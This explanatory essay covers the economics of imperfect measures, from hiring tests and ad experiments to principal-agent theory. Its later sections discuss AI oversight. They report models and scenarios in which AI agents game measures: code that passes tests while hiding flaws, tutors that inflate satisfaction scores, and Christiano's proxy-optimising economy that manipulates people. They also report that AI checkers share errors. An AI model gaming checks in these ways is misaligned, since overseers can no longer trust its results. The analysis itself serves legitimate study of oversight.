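Industrial psychologists have used a formula for the value of a better hiring test since the mid-twentieth century. It carries the names of Brogden, Cronbach and Gleser:

gain = N × T × Δρ × SD × z − extra testing cost.

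N is the number of people hired and T is how many years they stay. Δρ is the improvement in the test's validity, and SD is the standard deviation, in dollars, of the yearly value of employees' work. The average test score of those hired is z, measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. The formula adds money, people and years to the selection formula for noisy measures. Doubling either the improvement in validity or the number of people hired doubles the gain before costs.

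Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979), in *Impact of Valid Selection Procedures on Work-Force Productivity*, applied it to a programming aptitude test for the US federal government. The government hired 618 programmers a year, who stayed for an average of 9.69 years. To estimate SD, the researchers asked supervisors how much the work of an average, a very good and a poor programmer was worth. The answers implied an SD of $10,413 a year. The researchers put the test's validity at 0.76.

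The estimated gain from using the test for one year ranged from $5.6 million to $97.2 million. The low figure assumes that the government hired 80% of applicants and already had a method with a validity of 0.5. In that case z is only 0.35, because a test can't improve the quality of hires much when an employer takes nearly everyone. The gain is then 618 × 9.69 × 0.26 × $10,413 × 0.35, or about $5.7 million before testing costs. The high figure assumes that the government hired 5% of applicants and that its previous method had zero validity.

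These estimates depend heavily on the supervisors' guesses and count work done nine years later at full value. Discounting at 10% a year would reduce them by about 38%. The gain to the whole economy is also smaller than the sum of employers' gains, because a good programmer hired by one employer is unavailable to the others. Society benefits only to the extent that people end up in jobs that suit them better.

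The validity figures have since come down too. Studies of existing employees may understate validity, because employers have already turned away the weakest applicants and the remaining scores vary less. Earlier researchers adjusted for this, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that they often adjusted by too much. The new estimates lower the average validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same planned questions, from 0.51 to 0.42. Other researchers dispute how large the adjustment should be.

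If the programming test had a validity of 0.31 instead of 0.76, the highest estimate would fall from $97 million to about $40 million. In the case that gave the lowest estimate, the test would be worse than the method it replaced. This is only an illustration, because Sackett and colleagues did not re-estimate the validity of that test.

The revision also changes which method looks best. The old figures gave employers no reason to prefer structured interviews to ability tests, but on the new ones, interviews lead by 0.11 in validity. At the 1979 value of SD, this difference is worth about $1,600 per hire per year to an employer that hires one applicant in five, before subtracting the cost of the interviews. Checking the validity of existing methods can therefore be valuable even if nobody invents a new one.

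### Adverts that people learn to ignore

Online companies can test a change on millions of users within days, but a short test may miss how people adapt. Showing more adverts usually raises revenue at once, but if the adverts are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them and revenue falls. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this effect.

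Google researchers showed one group of users a changed set of adverts for a period, while a comparison group saw the usual ones. Both groups then saw the same adverts, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked must have come from what the first group had learned. People clicked less after seeing adverts that were irrelevant or led to poor web pages, and more after seeing good ones. The researchers then built a model that predicted this learning from measurements available in a short test, so that Google would not have to wait for every result.

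A small learned effect can reverse a decision. If extra adverts raise revenue by 4% at first but people's willingness to click then drops by 5%, revenue would be 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988 of its old level. The change would look profitable in a short test but lose 1.2% of revenue in the long run. Google used the findings to give advert quality more weight in its auctions, and halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues concluded that reducing adverts could be neutral or even positive for a business in the long term.

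They did not publish the gain in dollars, and all three worked for Google, so outsiders cannot check how much the better measure earned. The measure is also still a proxy, because it captures clicks that users stop making but not other harms to them, such as time spent on a purchase they regret. In this case, what satisfied users also raised revenue over a long enough period, but that will not be true of every product.

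### Returns to a shared standard

Some of the highest estimates concern standards that an entire industry uses. NIST sells samples of fuel with a certified sulphur content, which laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. Sulphur affects a fuel's price and whether it meets pollution limits, so measurement errors lead to disputes, wasted processing and excess emissions. Martin, Gallaher and O'Connor (2000) estimated in a study for NIST that the benefits of these samples were 113 times their cost. A similar study that year estimated a ratio of 4.5 for NIST's cholesterol standards.

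The ratios are this high partly because NIST pays to certify a material once, and thousands of measurements then become more accurate. The estimates rely partly on what companies said they would have done without the standards, which is hard to verify. NIST also chose which programmes to study, so the results may not be typical. The ratio of 113 is an average over the whole programme, and the next dollar spent on sulphur standards might return almost nothing if the existing samples are already accurate enough for most buyers.

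### When more precision stops paying

The case against spending more begins with how slowly random error shrinks. Averaging four independent measurements halves the error of one, and halving it again takes 16. Take 1,000 candidates and a measurement with a validity of 0.5. Suppose one standard deviation of true value is worth $100,000 and each measurement costs $10 per candidate:

| Measurements per candidate | Validity | Value of the best candidate's lead | Cost of measuring | Net gain |
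|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $162,000 | $10,000 | $152,000 |
| 2 | 0.63 | $205,000 | $20,000 | $185,000 |
| 4 | 0.76 | $245,000 | $40,000 | $205,000 |
| 8 | 0.85 | $276,000 | $80,000 | $196,000 |
| 16 | 0.92 | $297,000 | $160,000 | $137,000 |
| 32 | 0.96 | $310,000 | $320,000 | −$10,000 |

The best number of measurements is about five. The second measurement adds $43,000 of value and costs $10,000, while going from 16 to 32 adds $13,000 and costs $160,000. A buyer can delay diminishing returns by repeating the measurement only for the leading candidates, but cannot avoid them.

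This is compatible with the claim that 0.1 of validity is worth a great deal in drug discovery. In the table, each extra 0.1 of validity is worth $32,000 regardless of the starting level, but its cost rises steeply as validity approaches 1. Scannell and Bosley's result covers the value of validity but not its cost, so it supports heavy spending only where a substantial improvement is still affordable.

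Returns diminish sooner when part of the error is systematic. If repeating the measurement cannot reduce a third of the error variance in this example, validity can never exceed 0.71, and the best number of measurements falls to about three. In CAST, counting extra heartbeats more precisely would not have saved anyone, because the investigators were counting the wrong thing. In such a case, the money would have been better spent on following patients for longer.

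Adding different tests also has diminishing returns. In Scannell and Bosley's example with correlations of 0.9, one test gives a hit rate of about 69%. A second raises it to 82%, a third to about 88% and a fourth to 91%, while the number of compounds screened per success rises from 14 to 22. The third and fourth tests would be worthwhile only if choosing a bad option is very expensive, as it often is in medicine but seldom is with two versions of a web page.

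Measurement is also worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Regulators let companies start the first human trials of many cancer drugs with relatively little evidence that the drugs work in animals. Scannell and colleagues report that some companies still spend heavily on animal studies that predict patients' responses poorly, perhaps because review boards and doctors expect to see the results. Where no available test would substantially improve the choice, they recommend spending as little as possible on testing.

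## Paying for measured output, by people and by AI

An employee whose pay depends on a score can change how they work to raise it, unlike a compound in a drug screen. A poor measure can therefore lower the value of the work as well as make good work hard to recognise. Economists have modelled this since the early 1990s, mostly for employees and managers. A 2026 model extends this to an economy where AI agents do much of the work.

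### When a fixed wage is best

Economic theory used to treat performance pay as a trade-off between motivating employees and exposing them to risk, which made it puzzling that so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, some much harder to measure than others, and that a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest.

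One of their examples is home remodelling. A homeowner wants the work finished on time, which is easy to check, but also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are harder to check. Suppose a contractor will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how they divide the time. The homeowner can ask for four hours on speed and four on care. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor earns more by moving each hour from care to speed, so all eight go to speed. A larger bonus might produce a ten-hour day, but all ten hours would go to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

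The shift is this extreme because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that compete only partly. A teacher can teach basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

b = B₁ − d × B₂,

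where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of basic skills and of higher-order thinking, and d is how much higher-order teaching the school loses for each extra unit of basic skills. If both are worth $10 and d is 0.6, the bonus should be $4, not $10. If d is 1, it should be zero. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, d is negative and the bonus should exceed $10.

If the school could also measure higher-order thinking and pay $10 for it, it could safely pay the full $10 for basic skills. Measuring one task better can therefore raise the value of a measure the employer already has. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why commercial building contracts often include bonuses or penalties for timing but home remodelling contracts seldom do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better than homeowners can.

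The theory also fits the fast-food business of the time. Chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a large sales bonus could neglect the restaurant at the company's expense, whereas a franchisee who neglected it would lose part of its value. The comparison is only suggestive, since the restaurants and managers may have differed in other ways.

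An employer with a poor measure has options besides a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one person the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) suggest appointing a manager who cares more than the investors do about the activity that is harder to measure, such as social impact. The company can then reward profit strongly without the manager neglecting the other activity.

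### What happened when Quebec weakened its fees

A change in how Quebec pays its doctors provides figures for how much effort moves. Until 1999 most of the doctors concerned earned a fee for each service. The province then offered an alternative with a fixed daily payment and smaller fees. Dumont, Fortin, Jacquemet and Shearer (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, estimated how the doctors who switched changed their work:

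| Activity | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of billable services | −6.15% |
| Hours spent seeing patients | −2.57% |
| Time per service | +3.81% |
| Time on teaching and administration | +7.9% |

The old fees did not pay for teaching, administration or longer appointments, and doctors did more of all three when the fees became smaller, as the theory predicts. This does not show that the old fees were a mistake, because patients received about 6% fewer services and the study did not measure whether longer appointments improved their health. Doctors also chose whether to switch, so those who kept the old fees might have responded differently.

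Reforms in the other direction have also shifted effort. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) describes a business school at the University of Rochester that changed how it evaluated and rewarded staff in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, but research output declined.

### The cost of pointing in the wrong direction

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is how far it rewards the wrong mix of tasks, and its risk, which comes from random error. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how each property reduces the surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of doing it.

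Let the vector a list the employee's effort on each task. The vector f lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and g lists how much that unit adds to the measure. The value of the work is f·a (each effort times its worth, summed), and the measure is g·a. Effort costs the employee ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts. The employee makes no effort without a bonus, which pays b per unit of the measure.

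1. The employee chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − ½|a|², which gives a = bg.
2. The surplus is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².
3. The best bonus is b = f·g/|g|², and it gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
4. An employer who could dictate the effort on every task would choose a = f, for a surplus of ½|f|².
5. The first surplus as a share of the second is (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

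Suppose a programmer can write code and test it, and a unit of effort on either is worth 1, so f is (1, 1). If the employer counts only the writing, g is (1, 0) and θ is 45°. The best bonus is 1, and the programmer does one unit of writing and no testing. This produces a value of 1 at an effort cost of ½, leaving a surplus of ½. With a measure that covered both tasks, the programmer would do one unit of each and the surplus would be 1, so counting only the writing yields half the possible surplus. If testing were 1.73 times as valuable as writing, θ would be 60° and counting only the writing would yield a quarter.

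Counting something worthless can be as harmful. According to Thiele, AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that the programs were longer than necessary. If padding a program is worth nothing but raises the count as much as useful code does, f is (1, 0), g is (1, 1), and θ is again 45°.

At the best bonus, the employee's total effort is cos θ times what it would be with a perfect measure, and each unit of effort is worth cos θ times as much. The surplus is therefore proportional to cos² θ, and raising cos θ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 44%. In the earlier problem of choosing the best of many candidates, the same increase in ρ raised the gain by only 20%, because the candidates did not respond to the measure.

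An employer who does not notice the distortion may also pay too much. With a bonus of 2 in the first programming example, the programmer writes two units of code, which are worth 2 and cost 2, so there is no surplus.

### Adding noise and risk

Most employees dislike pay that depends on luck. If r is the strength of this dislike and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure, a bonus of b costs the employee a further ½rb²σ². The best bonus is then smaller, and the share of the possible surplus becomes

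cos²θ / (1 + N), where N = rσ²/|g|².

| Angle θ | N = 1 | N = 0.5 | N = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 12.5% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 45° | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 30° | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 0° | 50% | 66.7% | 100% |

Suppose the possible surplus is $100,000 per employee per year, θ is 45° and N is 1, so the employer and employee together get $25,000. Removing either all the noise or all the distortion adds $25,000. Removing both adds $75,000, so the second improvement adds $50,000, twice as much as the first.

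Reducing the angle by 10° is most valuable when the measure is mediocre. Without noise, going from 50° to 40° adds 17 percentage points, but going from 10° to 0° adds only three. If employees are indifferent to risk, random error causes no loss in this model, but the loss from distortion is unchanged.

Noise and distortion are hard to compare when tasks affect each other. Budde shows that the cosine formula assumes that tasks are independent and equally hard for the employee. In one of his examples, only the first of two tasks has value, but the measure rewards both equally. The measure captures three-quarters of the surplus, because doing either task makes the other easier and the employee should therefore do some of both anyway. The formula would give only half, based on the 45° angle. Budde also shows that if the employee dislikes risk enough, this distorted measure is better than a perfectly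 aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds more generally that the best measure leans towards tasks the employee finds easy.

Under the cosine formula, every measure has some value unless the angle is exactly 90°, but Holmstrom and Milgrom find cases where any bonus does harm. The results differ because the formula assumes that employees do nothing without a bonus, while Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they do useful work. An employer with conscientious staff therefore has more to lose from a distorted measure than the formula suggests.

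### Who gains when an employer improves the measure

Thiele studies employers who can pay for extra measures to reduce distortion. His employees are indifferent to risk, but the employer cannot charge them for taking the job, so it pays only half the efficient bonus. The employer's profit is half of cos²θ times the possible surplus, and the employee gains half as much as the employer. If the possible surplus is $100,000, reducing the angle θ from 45° to 30° adds $12,500 to profit and $6,250 to the employee's gain. The employer would reject a measure that achieves this reduction but costs $15,000 a year, although it is worth $18,750 to the two of them together.

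Extra measures need not carry equal weight in pay. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which draws on the contracts of car dealership managers, reports that firms appear to base the main bonus on the best available measure and use other measures to balance it.

Choosing the measure at random can also save money, because the employer has to measure only one task each time. Manheim recommends randomisation and secrecy to reduce manipulation. Suppose the employer in the programming example announces that a coin toss after the work is finished will decide whether pay depends on writing or testing. A programmer who is indifferent to risk will then treat both as equally important, and a bonus of 2 produces the ideal one unit of each. But the method makes employees' pay depend more on luck, which may seem unfair to them, and it cannot help with a task that nobody can measure.

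### An economy short of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when AI makes most work cheap, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In their basic model, tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and each task i has two costs:

- The cost to automate it is i/K, where K is the available computing power and knowledge.
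- The cost to verify it is w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is how long the true outcome takes to appear, and S is the stock of human experience.

The delay t may be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, or years for an investment in a start-up. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than a budget B. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

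As an illustration, suppose people can afford to check 60% of tasks, and that these are no easier or harder to automate than the rest. More computing power then raises the share that AI can do cheaply from 50% to 90%:

| Share of all tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 50% | 90% |
| Affordable to check | 60% | 60% |
| Both (the verifiable share) | 30% | 54% |
| Cheap to automate but not affordable to check | 20% | 36% |
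| Measurability gap | −10 points | 30 points |

Competition pushes firms to automate the unchecked tasks as well. Some of the resulting output meets the measures but not the intention behind them, which Catalini and colleagues call counterfeit utility. Their examples include a program that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, an AI tutor that gets high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, and a fund that earns steady returns by taking on a rare but ruinous risk. Each uses real resources and looks valuable until the fault appears.

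Waste equals (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L, where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human oversight raises τ and the measurability gap lowers it, so that τ settles at T/(T + ηG), where T is the time people spend on oversight, G is the gap (when positive), and η is how sensitive τ is to the gap.

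In the "after" column, s is 54/90, or 60%. If η is 1 and people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, τ settles at 0.25 and 30% of the agents' work is wasted. Tripling the oversight raises τ to 0.5 and reduces the waste to 20%. Nobody has measured η, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

### What the model assumes and what it derives

The equations imply that as computing power grows without limit, AI can do every task cheaply, but the verifiable share can never exceed the share that people can afford to check. A larger checking budget, more experienced people or faster feedback would each raise that limit. If people get less practice, the stock of experience falls in proportion.

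The most important claims are closer to assumptions:

- Computing power lowers the cost of doing work but not the cost for people to check it.
- Automation takes away the junior work through which people become experts.
- AI behaviour drifts from human intentions in proportion to the measurability gap.
- When AI checks AI, shared errors make this drift much faster.

Under the first assumption and with a fixed stock of experience, the gap must widen as long as AI can take on more tasks. The model therefore describes what would happen if checking stayed expensive, but it isn't evidence that checking will stay expensive.

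The gap is also an imperfect guide to the risk. In the "before" column it is negative, so τ does not drift, yet AI can cheaply do 20% of all tasks in cases where people cannot afford to check the work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this share, not the gap, drives the danger. Their production equation also counts only verified AI work as productive, so an unchecked agent that did exactly what people wanted would cause no waste but would add nothing to output. In practice, plenty of unchecked work is useful.

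The claim that lost experience makes checking more expensive depends on wages. In the basic model the wage w is fixed, so halving experience S doubles the cost of checking. But Catalini and colleagues also consider wages that rise faster than experience. If w is proportional to S^1.5, the cost of checking is proportional to S^0.5, so halving experience lowers the cost by 29%. A shortage of experts might well push their wages up rather than down, but the basic model does not determine wages.

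Some evidence suggests that junior work is shrinking. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. It will take years to see whether this leads to a shortage of expert checkers. The outcome depends partly on whether simulated practice can replace paid experience.

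### Will checking stay expensive?

Mathematics is the clearest case of work that is easy to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026, and that he had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A person reading one line every five seconds would have needed about 12 working years to read it all.

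This doesn't contradict Catalini and colleagues, who give mathematical proofs as an example of easy verification. They also count any check that becomes automatic, such as a unit test, as part of the work rather than as verification. By that definition, the remaining checking always needs people, but how much of the economy it covers is an open question that the definition can't settle.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can specify exactly what makes a business strategy or legal advice correct. Even in software, a program can match its formal specification and still not do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues cite Google's DORA reports, in which greater use of AI was associated with less stable software delivery, even though people felt more productive. Hidden errors could explain this pattern, but so could other problems, such as releasing larger changes at once.

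AI judges could take over some of this checking, but the earlier evidence on panels of judges shows that they share errors. If each judge misses 10% of faults, nine fully independent judges would all miss the same fault about once in a billion cases. If the nine provide only as much information as two independent judges, they miss about one fault in a hundred, which is still a tenth as many as a single judge misses.

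Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic. They multiply the drift by a factor κ, much larger than 1, when AI does the checking. If AI checking shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.05, the drift gets worse only if κ exceeds 6. They do not estimate κ. Their formula also makes AI checking cheaper as computing power grows, until the measured gap closes and the drift stops, whatever κ is. Their warning about false confidence therefore makes sense only if the gap in the drift equation is calculated from what people can verify, excluding tasks that only an AI has approved.

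People may not have to check everything, since occasional trusted checks prevented most of the plateaus in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Faster measures can also lower the model's cost of verification, which falls by four-fifths if a valid surrogate shows after two years what would otherwise take ten.

The assumption that checking stays expensive therefore looks wrong for work with exact specifications and too strong for work that people can check by sampling. It is most plausible for work whose results take years to appear and have no valid early measure.

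### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

Paul Christiano described a similar danger in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, seven years before his warning at the Hinton Lectures. The first part of the essay is about an economy that gradually comes to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade a voter can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method doesn't work for helping the voter decide well, because no quick result shows whether the decision was a good one. Christiano makes the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

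Machine learning greatly strengthens trial and error, so it helps more with goals that are easy to measure. In Christiano's scenario, companies would use it to pursue profit and police forces to reduce complaints, and at first this would bring real benefits. Over time, more of the measured improvement would come from manipulating customers or suppressing complaints. People would notice and repair the proxies for a while, but Christiano expects the system to become too complex to repair by reasoning about it. They would then have to rely on further trial and error, which needs a measure of its own. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, and a country that held back would fall behind.

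The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that economists have studied unfaithful agents for decades and have not found that more capable agents leave their employers worse off. Agents usually keep some of the gains, but the employer still benefits from hiring them. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* They found that it does not contradict Christiano but gives him little support, partly because few of its models include an agent far more capable than its employer. The models also usually assume that courts will enforce the contract, which might not be true in an economy of very capable AI.

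Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that employers often choose not to pay by a measure they know is poor, so a bad measure need not determine what workers do. A developer can likewise optimise an AI system less against a poor measure. But someone has to notice the distortion first, and competition can discourage restraint. If customers can see one firm's lower price but not its lower quality, a more careful competitor loses business, and the market as a whole shifts towards firms that do well on the measure.

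People can also use AI to improve the measures. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ability to judge results improves as fast as the ability to produce results that look good. METR found that models do better on tasks with automatic checkers than on tasks requiring judgement, which is consistent with Christiano's account. The finding is weak evidence for his conclusion, because models have also improved on hard-to-score tasks and he was describing a process that might take decades.

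### Paying for measures that benefit everyone

Even if better measures are technically possible, the market may not supply enough of them. When a firm discovers how an AI agent fails, other firms can avoid the same failure, but the first firm pays the full cost of finding it. Unchecked errors also harm people other than the firm's customers. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat verification as a public good.

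In their model each firm bears a fraction ϑ of the damage from its unverified work and chooses its checking effort accordingly. Suppose checking prevents damage in proportion to the effort, while its cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm that bears a fifth of the damage then does a fifth of the checking that would be best for society, and delivers 36% of the possible net benefit.

Making firms liable for harm would raise ϑ and give them a reason to pay for checking. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and capital requirements for firms that deploy highly autonomous agents. Compulsory insurance matters because, under liability alone, a firm with $10 million in assets would pay at most a tenth of $100 million in damage. But insurers need records of past failures to set prices, so regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and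 logs of what agents did. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

Liability is also a kind of performance pay, with the same weakness as a bonus for speed. Courts can award damages only for harm that someone can prove and trace to a firm. If the penalties are severe, firms may move effort from preventing gradual or widespread harm to preventing the kinds that lead to lawsuits.

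Governments can also pay for measurement directly. Catalini and colleagues propose public funding for test suites, records of rare failures, registries of long-term outcomes, and independent researchers who look for faults in widely used systems. Suppose a test suite costs $10 million and would save each of 50 firms $1 million. No firm would build it alone, although it would save them $50 million in total. The firms could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A private supplier could sell access, but it would exclude firms that cannot afford the price, even though serving one more would cost almost nothing.

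Publishing a test for AI can make it less reliable, a problem that NIST's sulphur standards do not have. Developers can train models on a published test, and models have looked up benchmark answers online. A public body could publish its methods and results while keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly. It would then have to keep paying for new questions, and other people would have to trust a test that they cannot inspect.
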